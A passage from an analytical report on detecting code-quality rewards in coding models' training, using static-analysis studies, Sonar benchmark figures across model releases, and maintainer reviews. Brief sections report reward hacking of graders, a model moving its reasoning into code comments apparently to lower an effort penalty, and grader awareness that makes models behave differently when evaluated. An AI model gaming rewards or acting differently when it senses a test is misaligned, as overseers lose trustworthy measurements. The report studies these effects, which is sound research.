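Kadam also tested methods that don't change the model's weights. Asking for better code in a single prompt raised the number of issues per kLOC on all four models in the main experiment. Repeatedly feeding checker findings back to the model removed many more issues than best-of-four, but the AI judge rated the resulting code lower on every model. Heavy optimisation against a checker may have a similar effect in training. In a wider comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, which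 is the same method as best-of-four but with a varying number of attempts, and about two would be expected to do so by chance.

Across 13 current models, those that solved more new programming-contest problems wrote cleaner code, even without being asked to. The correlation between success on these problems and maintainability issues per thousand lines of code was −0.96. This doesn't prove that capability causes cleaner code, because the developers of the more capable models may also have rewarded quality more. But if a model has also become much better at programming since the previous release, a drop in its issue count is weak evidence of a reward.

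### Rewards learned from preferences

A reward model can judge naming, structure or clarity even where no checker has a rule for them. Paul and colleagues built reward models for code in sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. A developer can use these models to score code on one or more of five criteria: readability and maintainability, security, correctness, speed, and memory use. The researchers also assembled a benchmark of about 8,900 preferences in eight programming languages to measure how accurately reward models choose the better code.

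Scoring ability transferred strongly between programming languages. This suggests a way to distinguish a preference reward from one based on Pylint, which checks only Python. A preference reward could directly improve code in many languages, while a Pylint reward would affect other languages only if the model carried its Python habits over to them.

The GitHub changes that Paul and colleagues used as training data each affected a single file. Such a change may show that a name became clearer or a function shorter, but it usually can't show that the code duplicated something elsewhere in the project. A model trained against this kind of scorer would probably improve more within files than in its use of the surrounding codebase. The research tests only how well the scorers rank code and doesn't measure what a model trained on those scores would write.

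Human voters probably also favour what is easy to see. A person who quickly compares two snippets will notice descriptive names, comments, spacing and type annotations. Finding a duplicated business rule or an awkward division of responsibilities takes much longer. The annotators in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment simply clicked on the snippet they thought was better. A coding model trained with a reward model built from votes like these should improve most on features that reviewers notice quickly.

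### What smaller developers disclose

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the clearest commercial description of a quality grader. Its post *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, October 2025) lists three ways of grading the model's work during reinforcement learning: ordinary tests, rubrics for "code quality and approach", and an agent that tries out finished features in a browser. Many training tasks used all three. The post supports claim 3 because it identifies a rubric as the form of the reward, but it doesn't state how much weight the rubric had.

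Teo and colleagues say that models rewarded only for passing tests write overly verbose code with too many try-catch blocks, which intercept errors. A rubric reward should therefore reduce both, but they don't report measuring this. They also say that SWE-1.5's training was fairly small and that they expect much stronger effects on code quality in later models, so weak signs of the reward in SWE-1.5's code would be consistent with a real reward. Experts also tried to cheat the graders so that Cognition could fix the loopholes, which should make the most obvious signs of reward hacking rarer.

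In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe SWE-1.6, which started from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5 and used about a hundred times as much compute for reinforcement learning. They say it avoids unnecessary unit tests and documentation, but they don't mention a quality grader or explain what caused the change. They also don't establish that Cognition kept the SWE-1.5 rubrics, so the rubrics may not have caused the improvement.

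Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor bases the reward on correctness, succinctness and "conformance to software engineering principles", and mentions additional rewards for coding style. This supports claim 2 but not claim 3, because Cursor doesn't say whether a checker, a rubric grader or something else scored the style. Unlike Robeyns and Aitchison, Cursor did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, to avoid magnifying small differences between equally correct attempts. The weight of the style reward therefore mattered even when every attempt passed.

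Composer 2 also shows how training can change comments by accident. Cursor noticed during reinforcement learning that the model had begun to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and says it adds behaviour rewards when problems like this appear. An outsider who measured comment density at that point could have mistaken the habit for a reward for documentation. Cursor doesn't explain the cause, but one possibility is its penalty for long work:

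penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the amount of thinking, the text of tool calls, the number of turns and other measures of effort, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty, and raising it from 3 to 8 adds another 2. Extra effort therefore increases the penalty most on short tasks. If text in tool calls, which includes the code, counted for less than thinking, the model could lower its penalty by moving its reasoning into code comments. The penalty also gives the model a reason to write shorter code, even if nobody scores the code for style.

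Cosine, another coding company, describes the most specific set of targets. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) explains that the company trained its Lumen Outpost model with penalties for four kinds of waste or disorder in an edit:

- unnecessary branching, deep nesting and over-engineering;
- new code that duplicates functions already in the project;
- unused variables, imports and other dead code;
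- departures from the conventions of the surrounding code.

Lumen Outpost also earned reward for small patches and for reusing existing code. Cosine says it reconstructed the surrounding codebase to judge these properties, because a function that looks fine alone may duplicate one in another file. An edit could pass its tests and still lose reward. These are the company's own claims, and the post doesn't identify the scorer or give the weights.

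Cosine reports that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher on the Slop-Bench benchmark than Kimi K2.6, the model it was built on. It calls this an improvement of about 28%, which implies that the score rose from roughly 20% to 26%. The comparison measures the combined effect of all the training Cosine added, including training for correctness. A fair test of the penalties would compare Lumen Outpost with a version trained in the same way but without them.

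Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, by contrast, describes software-engineering training in detail but does not list readability or maintainability among the things graded. The training included more than 265,000 validated tasks from public GitHub projects, and a solution had to make failing tests pass without breaking others. AI feedback covered how well the model interpreted the task, how helpful it was and how well it worked through the steps ("trajectory quality"). The model may still have had a code-quality reward, since trajectory quality could include some judgement of the code.

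Microsoft AI also found that AI rubrics for general responses tended to make answers longer and more heavily styled. It countered this by penalising responses whose length fell outside a normal range for the task. A rubric for code could similarly lead to more comments and documentation than a programmer would want, but the finding concerns chat rather than code.

### Expected traces

The table below lists predictions based on these cases. "Observed" means someone measured the effect in generated code or showed it in examples. "Reasoned" means the prediction follows from how the reward works but has not been tested directly.

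| Form of reward | Expected trace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Findings fall much more than complexity or readers' ratings improve | Observed by Kadam on two models |
| Static analysis | More type annotations and fewer unused imports, where the checker covers them | Observed in examples from Robeyns and Aitchison, with exceptions |
| Static analysis | Shorter code when the score counts total findings | Observed by Robeyns and Aitchison; the cause is reasoned |
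| Static analysis | Larger gains in languages the checker covers | Reasoned |
| Human preference comparisons | Better names, layout and comments, with less change in hidden duplication | Reasoned |
| Reward model | The same visible features improve, across many languages | Reasoned; Paul and colleagues observed transfer in the scorer only |
| Reward model trained on single-file changes | Tidier files, but little extra reuse of code elsewhere in the project | Reasoned |
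| Rubric grader | Gains on the listed criteria, such as less verbosity and fewer try-catch blocks | Reasoned from the aims of Teo and colleagues |
| Rubric grader | Longer, more heavily documented code unless another reward controls length | Reasoned; Microsoft AI observed a similar effect in chat |
| Penalties for wasteful edits, scorer unknown | Smaller patches and more reuse of existing functions | Reasoned; Cosine claims only an overall benchmark gain |

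Only the static-analysis predictions have direct support from code, and that support comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. Comment density alone is a particularly poor guide to a model's rewards. It could rise because reviewers like comments, because a rubric rewards them, or because a model has started reasoning in them, as Composer 2 did. A length penalty could lower it even when a style reward was in use.

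The contrast between scored and unscored properties is more informative, but an outsider doesn't know which properties the developer scored. A reasonable first guess is that a static-analysis reward would use popular tools such as Pylint or MyPy. If those tools reported far fewer problems while nesting, duplication and blind human ratings stayed the same, that would be evidence for a static-analysis reward over a preference reward. Improvement on all of these measures would fit a rubric or reward model better, but it would also fit a model that had become better at programming in general.

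## Measuring style changes between releases

If a developer starts or stops rewarding code quality, the change should show up in how successive releases solve the same problems. Outsiders can run this comparison themselves or use published figures. Either way, small choices in sampling and counting can create a trend unrelated to training.

### How to run the comparison

The aim is to change the model and nothing else. The procedure has six steps:

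1. Choose the tasks, prompt, settings and measures in advance, and use the same ones for every release.
2. Have each release attempt every task several times.
3. Compare the releases task by task, then average the differences.
4. Give an interval for each average.
5. Analyse correct solutions separately, on tasks that both releases solved.
6. Report totals per task as well as densities per line.

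In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) held conditions constant by giving five models identical prompts for 4,442 Java tasks and setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. All three work at Sonar, which sells SonarQube and has since tested many newer models on almost the same tasks. Sonar's public leaderboard uses each model's default or recommended settings, so if a developer changes those settings in a new release, comparisons between releases will reflect that change as well as any change in training.

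Repeated attempts are necessary because a model can write different code each time it is given the same task. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort. Sonar normally makes one attempt per task, although Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reports ten runs of that model.

Attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so ten attempts at each of 500 tasks carry less information than one attempt at each of 5,000. The bootstrap, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, can allow for this. A program draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each task together, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

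Comparing task by task usually makes the interval narrower. For example, Sonar (2026) measured pass rates of 82.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 5 on the same 544 tasks, a net gain of about 31 tasks. Let *a* be the number of tasks that only the newer model solved, *b* the number that only the older one solved, and *n* the total. The standard error of the gain is:

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

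If Opus 5 solved 31 extra tasks and lost none, the 95% interval is 5.7 ± 1.9 percentage points. If it solved 51 extra tasks and lost 20, the interval widens to ± 3.0. Someone who has only the two percentages must treat them as results from separate sets of tasks, which gives ± 4.1. All three intervals are above zero, but a gain of 3 points would be clear with the first margin but doubtful with the last.

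Choosing the measures in advance guards against cherry-picking. Sabra and colleagues applied about 550 SonarQube rules, and Sonar sorts the findings into dozens of categories. Some categories will change between any two releases, so someone who picks categories after seeing the results can find support for the claim that almost any reward was used.

### Correctness, length and difficulty

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of style across models, shows why correct solutions need to be analysed separately. It covers 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that labels each problem easy, medium or hard. Huang and colleagues ran Pylint, SonarQube and Radon (which measures size and complexity) on every program, then repeated the analysis on the programs that had passed their tests.

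Leaving out failed programs can reverse a comparison. On hard problems, Pylint reported an average of 7.96 findings per program for Mistral-Large and 9.55 for OpenAI's o3, so Mistral-Large appeared to write cleaner code. Among correct programs, the averages were 10.23 for Mistral-Large and 9.71 for o3. A failed program can be short and have few findings because it omits part of the solution, which can lower the average for a model that fails often.

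Comparing only correct programs can also bias the results. A stronger release solves harder problems, which need longer code, so its correct programs may contain more findings even if its style hasn't changed. The fifth step therefore compares only tasks that both releases solved. Huang and colleagues instead separated the results by difficulty, which removes part of the bias. They also warn that averages for weaker models on hard tasks are based on few programs.

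Length has a strong effect of its own. To measure density, Huang and colleagues added up the findings in a group of programs, divided by the group's total source lines, and multiplied by 100. Their results for correct programs by Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, were:

| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines per program | 11.36 | 25.54 | 41.05 |
| Pylint findings per program | 5.19 | 10.24 | 13.87 |
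| Pylint findings per 100 SLOC | 45.68 | 40.08 | 33.78 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 SLOC | 5.55 | 5.83 | 5.80 |

The same model seems to get messier by Pylint findings per program and tidier by findings per line. One likely reason is that Pylint reports some problems, such as a missing description at the top, only once per file. A formula of 1.9 findings per program plus 0.29 per source line comes within 1% of the averages for easy and hard tasks and within 10% of the average for medium ones. If a model that followed this formula began writing longer programs, its findings per line would fall with no improvement in style. The choice of checker matters too, since SonarQube's findings per line hardly changed on the same programs.

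Some style differences remain after adjusting for length. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a model from Nvidia, had between 127 and 131 Pylint findings per 100 source lines at every difficulty level, at least about three times as many as Qwen3-235B. A difference that stays this large across tasks of different lengths is more likely to reflect training, whether or not a reward caused it.

Comment density also depends on the task. In correct programs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 94 comment lines per 100 source lines on easy problems to 45 on hard ones. The number of comments per program rose from 12 to 17, but the code became about three times as long. An outsider who tested one release on easy problems and the next on hard ones could report that comment density had halved even if the model hadn't changed.

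The averaging method can also matter. Suppose one program has 5 findings in 10 lines and another has 9 in 90. The method of Huang and colleagues gives the longer program more weight, so the result is 14 findings per 100 lines. Averaging the two programs' densities gives 30. Neither method is wrong, but a comparison between releases must use the same one for each release.

The choice of denominator can reverse the relationship between skill and quality. Sabra and colleagues found that, across all five models, the higher a model's pass rate, the fewer SonarQube issues it had per thousand lines. Ranking the models by issues per passing task almost reversed the order, and the weakest model appeared best. Their arithmetic shows that this second measure divides the issues in all programs, including failed ones, by an estimate of how many tasks the model solved, so it doesn't isolate the quality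 of correct code.

### Five releases of Claude Opus

Sonar's Java tests cover five releases of one model family, from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026. The figures come from four posts. *New data on code quality* (Sarkar) covers Opus 4.5, *The intelligence paradox* (Sarkar, 2026) compares 4.5 with 4.6, and *Claude Opus 4.7* (Sarkar) compares 4.6 with 4.7. Sonar's post on Opus 5 uses 4.8 as its baseline.

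Before lining up the comment densities, an outsider has to check that all the posts calculate them in the same way. Sonar defines the figures for 4.8 and 5 as a share of code plus comment lines, but Sarkar labels those for 4.6 and 4.7 "% of LOC", which suggests a share of code lines alone. Raw counts can settle the matter where Sonar gives them:

- Opus 5 wrote 107,517 comment lines and 916,813 lines of code. Dividing comments by the sum of the two gives 10.5%, the published figure. Dividing by code alone would give 11.7%.
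- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the study by Sabra and colleagues, wrote 56,459 comment lines and 288,126 lines of code. The sum gives the published 16.4%, whereas code alone would give 19.6%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol appears in Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, where the label is also "% of LOC". Its 11,713 comment lines and 750,198 lines of code give 1.54% by the sum and 1.56% by code alone. The published 1.5% fits only the sum.

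The label is therefore probably loose wording, and the denominators match. Even if the figures for 4.6 and 4.7 did use code alone, converting them would only lower 8.2% to 7.6% and 3.8% to 3.7%, leaving the pattern the same. Huang and colleagues divide by source lines alone, so comparing their figures with Sonar's requires a much larger correction. Gemini's 94 comments per 100 source lines would be 49% by Sonar's method.

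The table gives the published figures and some totals calculated from them, using 4,444 tasks for the first three releases and 4,441 for the last two. A dash marks a figure missing from these posts.

| Measure | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 639,465 | 566,389 | 336,283 | 391,456 | 916,813 |
| Lines per task | 144 | 127 | 76 | 88 | 206 |
| Comment density (share of code plus comments) | – | 8.2% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
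| Comment lines per task | – | 11.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 24.2 |
| Cognitive complexity per kLOC | – | 132.1 | 171.2 | 146.4 | 132.3 |
| Cognitive complexity per task | – | 16.8 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 27.3 |
| Issues per kLOC | 15.15 | 18.33 | 24.10 | 17.74 | 20.52 |
| Issues per task | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Pass rate, earlier posts | 83.62% | 82.38% | 82.52% | – | – |
| Pass rate, August 2026 refresh | – | 82.72% | 83.66% | 82.9% | 88.6% |

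The code shrank by almost half between 4.5 and 4.7, then grew to 2.7 times the length of 4.7's code by Opus 5. The number of comments per task also fell and then rose, but more sharply, and Opus 5 wrote about eight times as many as 4.7.

Models often rank differently by total than by density. Opus 4.7 had the most issues per thousand lines but fewer issues per task than 4.5 or 4.6, because its code shrank faster than its issue count. Cognitive complexity follows the same pattern. A reviewer would find each line of 4.7's code harder to follow than 4.6's, but each task would contain less complexity overall.

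Sarkar also reports a 50% rise in "cognitive computational complexity" between 4.5 and 4.6, from 4.13% to 6.20%. Because these figures are percentages, they appear to be the share of code smells in one category, not the cognitive complexity score in the table. Someone assembling a series from several posts could easily confuse the two.

These figures also break the rule about correct solutions, because they include code that Sonar can't check. In the latest version of the benchmark, Sonar can run tests for only 544 of the 4,441 tasks. The other 3,897 come from ComplexCodeEval, a collection based on open-source projects, and count toward the style measures whether or not the code works. A change in how the model handles these larger tasks could therefore account for most of the change in the figures between releases.

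### How far the measurement itself moves

When Sonar refreshed its leaderboard, its published pass rate for Opus 4.7 rose from 82.52% to 83.66%, with no new release of the model. The rate for Opus 4.6 appears in three posts as 82.38%, 82.55% and 82.72%. Opus 4.7 was almost tied with 4.6 before the refresh, but afterwards it led by nearly a percentage point and had also overtaken 4.8.

Sonar's post on Opus 5 doesn't explain what caused the revision. The number of tasks fell by three, but that alone would raise a pass rate by less than half a point, even if all three had been failures. Sonar may also have generated new answers, changed the tests or repaired the scoring. The revision for Opus 4.7 amounts to about six tasks out of 544, well within the uncertainty of a test this size. At a pass rate of 83%, the 95% interval is about ±3.2 points, treating the tasks as a sample from a larger set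 of similar ones. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are therefore indistinguishable on correctness, and only Opus 5 differs measurably from the rest.

An outsider can check whether the style measures are equally unsteady by comparing Sonar's two reports on GPT-5.5. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar say they re-ran the model "through the same analysis" to use it as a baseline for GPT-5.6. That could mean they generated new code or scanned the existing code again.

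| Measure for GPT-5.5 | First post | Later post | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 703,324 | 702,720 | −0.1% |
| Cognitive complexity per kLOC | 151.8 | 151.27 | −0.3% |
| Code smells per kLOC | 17.1 | 17.05 | −0.3% |
| Bugs per million lines | 520 | 504 | −3% |
| Vulnerabilities per million lines | 75 | 68 | −9% |

The common findings barely changed, while the rare ones changed more. Chance would produce this pattern, since 75 vulnerabilities per million lines means only about 53 in the whole test. Sarkar describes GPT-5.5's results as consistent across its ten runs but gives no intervals, and the first post may average over those runs, which would make its figures steadier than those from a single run. Even so, changes as large as the doubling of code volume in Opus 5 are very unlikely to be sampling noise, though a 9% change in vulnerabilities could easily be.

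Comparisons within one post are generally safer than comparisons across posts. Sonar reports Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from the same refresh, using identical categories, so the comparison between them is the most reliable in the Opus series. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from different refreshes, so changes in the rules or tasks could explain part of the fall in issue density from 24.10 to 17.74.

Copying errors are a separate hazard. In one copy of Sonar's post on Opus 5, the table gives the rate of missing completions as 88.6%, repeating the pass rate from the line above, while the text gives 0.83%. Recalculating figures where possible catches many such mistakes. In this post, the published density of 20.52 issues per thousand lines matches the reported 18,814 issues in 916,813 lines.

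### Which rewards fit the zigzag

A constant, strong reward for comments should have kept comment density high in every release, but comments per task fell by about three-quarters between 4.6 and 4.7. Some other pressure could have outweighed such a reward, but then the reward would no longer explain what the model wrote. Sabra and colleagues measured a similar drop between earlier Anthropic models, from a comment density of 16.4% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.1% in Claude Sonnet 4.

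Pressure for shorter output better explains the change in 4.7. Lines per task fell by 41%, cognitive complexity per task by 23%, and comment lines by 74%. A model that must write less and still pass the tests should cut comments before logic, because comments don't affect whether tests pass. Cursor's penalty for effort is one example of such pressure. A length penalty would count as a code-quality reward only if it scored the length of the code itself as a matter of style. This explanation fits the whole series only if Anthropic had weakened the pressure by Opus 5.

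From 4.7 to 4.8, issues per task fell by 14% while complexity per task stayed the same. This looks a little like the effect of a static-analysis reward, but the step also crosses a refresh. From 4.8 to 5, the density of code smells rose by 17%. That goes against Kadam's general finding that more capable models had fewer maintainability issues per line, and it makes a strong reward based on SonarQube's full rule set unlikely.

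The rise comes almost entirely from one category, however:

| Code smells per million lines | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections and generic types | 3,929 | 8,901 | +127% |
| Naming, style and documentation | 925 | 1,601 | +73% |
| Design and framework practices | 3,196 | 2,195 | −31% |
| Unused or redundant code | 1,819 | 994 | −45% |
| Excessive complexity | 1,443 | 790 | −45% |
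| Conditional logic | 1,055 | 507 | −52% |

The first category mostly covers Java code that declares a collection, such as a list, without stating what it contains. Excluding this category, the density of code smells would have fallen by about 16%. A developer whose checker ignored this problem but penalised dead code and deep nesting could have produced these results. This is a reason to examine categories separately, but doing so after seeing the results is risky because the explanation comes from the same figures it is meant to explain.

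Opus 5 may also have been trained with a reward learned from human preferences or applied through a rubric. The model wrote more comments, and its functions averaged 7.5 lines, down from 8.0. It left less unused code and fewer tangled conditions. Reviewers would probably welcome all of these changes. They would be less likely to welcome the rise in naming, style and documentation smells, although a model that writes more documentation has more chances to break documentation rules.

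However, a reward for passing tests could produce much of this pattern. Across the models that Huang and colleagues studied, those that solved more LiveCodeBench problems generally wrote longer code, often with more comments. Opus 5 solved more of Sonar's problems and did the same. The association was weaker when Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. There, the stronger models tended to have fewer findings and better maintainability scores without writing as much extra code. Most of Sonar's tasks come from neither benchmark, so it isn't clear which pattern to expect from them.

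Opus 5 may also be wordier than 4.8 in general. On Sonar's test it produced 3.6 times as many output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as 4.8, but only 2.3 times as much code. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 system card that the model's responses are longer than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations, which are unrelated to code style. However, Snorkel AI (2026) found that Opus 5 used substantially fewer output tokens than 4.8 on Senior SWE-bench, a test of realistic software engineering. Output tokens include more than finished code, but these results show that a rise in verbosity on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

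A reward hypothesis in which Anthropic changed the weight with each release could fit any sequence of numbers, so its fit to this one is no evidence for it. Changes in reasoning effort, or in how much a model learned from another model's outputs, could also produce a zigzag. The Opus series therefore counts against a strong, constant reward that targeted comments or SonarQube findings, but it does little to separate a modest or changing quality reward from no quality reward.

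### The GPT-5 series

OpenAI's releases are harder to compare because Sonar tested them at different settings. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 wrote 490,010 lines of code. GPT-5.2 wrote 974,379 at high effort. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1.2 million, according to a summary by AI Engineer (2026) of a talk by Sarkar. GPT-5.5 wrote 703,324 at medium effort. Because the setting changed along with the model, the rise and fall in these totals may not reflect differences between the models alone.

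The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more useful because both ran at high effort. Sarkar gives these densities:

| Findings per million lines | GPT-5.1 High | GPT-5.2 High | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic code smells | 4,426 | 3,453 | −22% |
| Design-practice violations | 1,840 | 2,293 | +25% |
| Concurrency issues | 241 | 470 | +95% |
| Resource leaks | 51 | 86 | +69% |
| Control-flow mistakes | 98 | 22 | −78% |

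A reader could conclude from generic smells alone that OpenAI had begun to reward cleaner code, or conclude the opposite from design violations alone. A broad, effective quality reward should have improved both, since both concern maintainability. The results would fit a narrower reward that covered generic smells but not design. They would also fit a change in the kind of program the model tends to write, with no quality reward.

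The other three rows describe bugs, which fall outside the definition of a code-quality reward, but they still help explain what changed. Concurrency issues arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. A model that uses concurrency twice as often can double its rate of these issues without handling it any worse. The fair measure would be issues per program that uses concurrency, which can't be calculated from the published density. The same objection applies to some style measures, since a model that uses collections more often has more opportunities to declare them badly.

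GPT-5.5 and the two GPT-5.6 variants also all ran at medium effort. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar found 17.05 code smells per thousand lines for GPT-5.5, 17.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23.31 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Comment density was 2.0%, 1.5% and 0.9%, respectively. The gap in smell density between Sol and Terra, which belong to the same generation, is about ten times the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5. An outsider who treated "GPT-5.6" as one model could report either stable maintainability or a sharp decline, depending on the variant tested.

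## Testing models on repositories they have not seen

Most of the measurements so far judged each program on its own. In a real repository, new code has to fit the code around it, so an outsider can see whether a model follows local conventions, keeps its changes small and reuses existing functions. Over repeated edits, the outsider can also see whether earlier choices make later work harder.

On its own, the commented version of the delivery-fee function is clearly better. But if the project kept every price in a settings file, measured weight in grams and already had a function called `is_heavy`, the commented version would break two local conventions and duplicate a check from another file. Its complexity score would not change, and a checker that reads one file at a time would find none of these problems.

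The effects of some rewards would show up only in tests on unfamiliar repositories. For example, Cosine describes penalties for duplicated functions and broken conventions. Standalone exercises can't reveal the effect of these penalties because they have no surrounding code.

### Finding unseen repositories

Well-known public projects make poor held-out repositories. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

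Memorization is a particular problem when measuring style. A model trained on a project's history can reproduce its conventions without inferring them from the files it is given, which would look like an ability to adapt. Testing on new commits to an old project doesn't solve this, because the model may have already learned the conventions from earlier code.

Private code is the safest choice. In Anthropic's *Securing the frontier*, an interview with JetBrains, the programming-tools company says it tests new models on private repositories because some are tuned to public benchmarks and do badly on real work. An outsider without private code can use a project first published after the model's training data ends, or pay programmers to write one. Three checks can then reveal exposure:

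1. Give the model the first half of several files and ask for the rest. Long matches in unusual names or comments suggest that it has seen them.
2. Describe a task without supplying the repository, and see whether the model names the right files or functions.
3. Rename the project's functions and variables throughout, then repeat the tasks. A large drop in performance suggests that the model relied on memory.

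Passing all three doesn't prove that a repository is unseen, since training can influence a model without leaving text that it can recite.

The outsider should also block internet access during the test, or the model may look up the answer. They should turn off data sharing too, because OpenAI trains on some Codex interactions and a repository used to test one release could end up in the training data of the next.

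The tasks should also look like ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models' awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment. If a prompt mentions an evaluation, the model may write the kind of code it associates with graders instead of the code a user would normally get.

### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers can judge properties that no checker measures. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. They were not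 told who or what had written any of the patches.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

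The maintainers recorded whether each rejected patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code or had poor code quality, and these reasons are more relevant to rewards than the total. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

METR's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about training for style, because METR tested plain GPT-5 and the statement concerned codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex. A good test of OpenAI's claim would be to have maintainers review patches that GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex wrote using the same harness.

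The number of quality rejections can mislead, because each patch has only one main reason for rejection. Take two models that each write 100 patches:

| Outcome | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't work | 60 | 30 |
| Works, rejected for quality | 20 | 35 |
| Accepted | 20 | 35 |
| Quality rejections among working patches | 50% | 50% |

The newer model has almost twice as many quality rejections, but its working code is no worse. METR saw a similar shift between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, when many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. An outsider should therefore compare quality rejection rates among working patches.

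The experiment is also limited evidence about training. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for design decisions. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. Code may therefore have been rejected because the model lacked instructions, even if its developer had rewarded quality in training.

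### FrontierCode: quality among passing patches

FrontierCode turns maintainers' judgments into a reusable test. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects. Cognition, which also trains its own coding models, says each task took over 40 hours. The full set is called Extended, the 100 hardest tasks form Main, and the 50 hardest form Diamond.

Each task has two kinds of criteria. Blockers are requirements a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it, while non-blockers cover qualities such as readability and type safety. Hidden tests check behaviour, scripts check the size and location of the change, and a language model grades the code against written criteria. A patch that misses any blocker fails and scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies.

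Passing therefore requires more than working code. In one task, the model has to send every warning in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was identical, but the maintainer treated the split as a blocker because redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` later would move only the first line.

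Since failing patches score zero, the average quality of passing patches can be calculated from the published totals:

average rubric share among passing patches = score ÷ pass rate

The Diamond and Main figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, as reproduced by Digital Applied and Agentpedia. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 come from an announcement by Cognition (2026).

| Model | Set | Score | Pass rate | Rubric share among passing patches |
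|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Diamond | 29.3% | 30.2% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Diamond | 13.4% | 14.5% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Diamond | 5.7% | 6.4% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Main | 46.3% | 48.8% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Main | 34.3% | 37.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Main | 25.5% | 28.2% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extended | 53.8% | 57.6% | 93% |

Fable 5 ranks ahead of Opus 4.8 on both Diamond and Main, and GPT-5.5 ranks last. But the differences are small, and most of Fable 5's lead comes from passing more often. If its passing patches on Main had been only as good as those of Opus 4.8, it would have scored 44.9%, so better rubric results among passing patches account for only 1.4 points of its 12-point lead.

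The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. With five attempts at each of 50 tasks, GPT-5.5's pass rate on Diamond represents only about 16 passing patches. Cognition's post gives GPT-5.5 a score of 6.3% on Diamond instead of 5.7%. Dividing 6.3% by the same pass rate would give 98% and move the model from last place to first. The two scores may come from different effort settings, so an outsider should always take the score and the pass rate from the same source.

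The rubric share may also make the models look more alike than they are. Cognition doesn't say how much weight the blockers carry, but if it's half, every passing patch starts with 50%, and a patch with a rubric share of 92% earned only 84% of the remaining weight. Each model also passes a different set of tasks, so Fable 5's average may include harder ones.

The share of working patches that fail a blocker for quality or scope would be more useful for detecting a reward. The `LOG_WARNING()` patch would count toward that share, but the published totals combine such failures with ordinary bugs.

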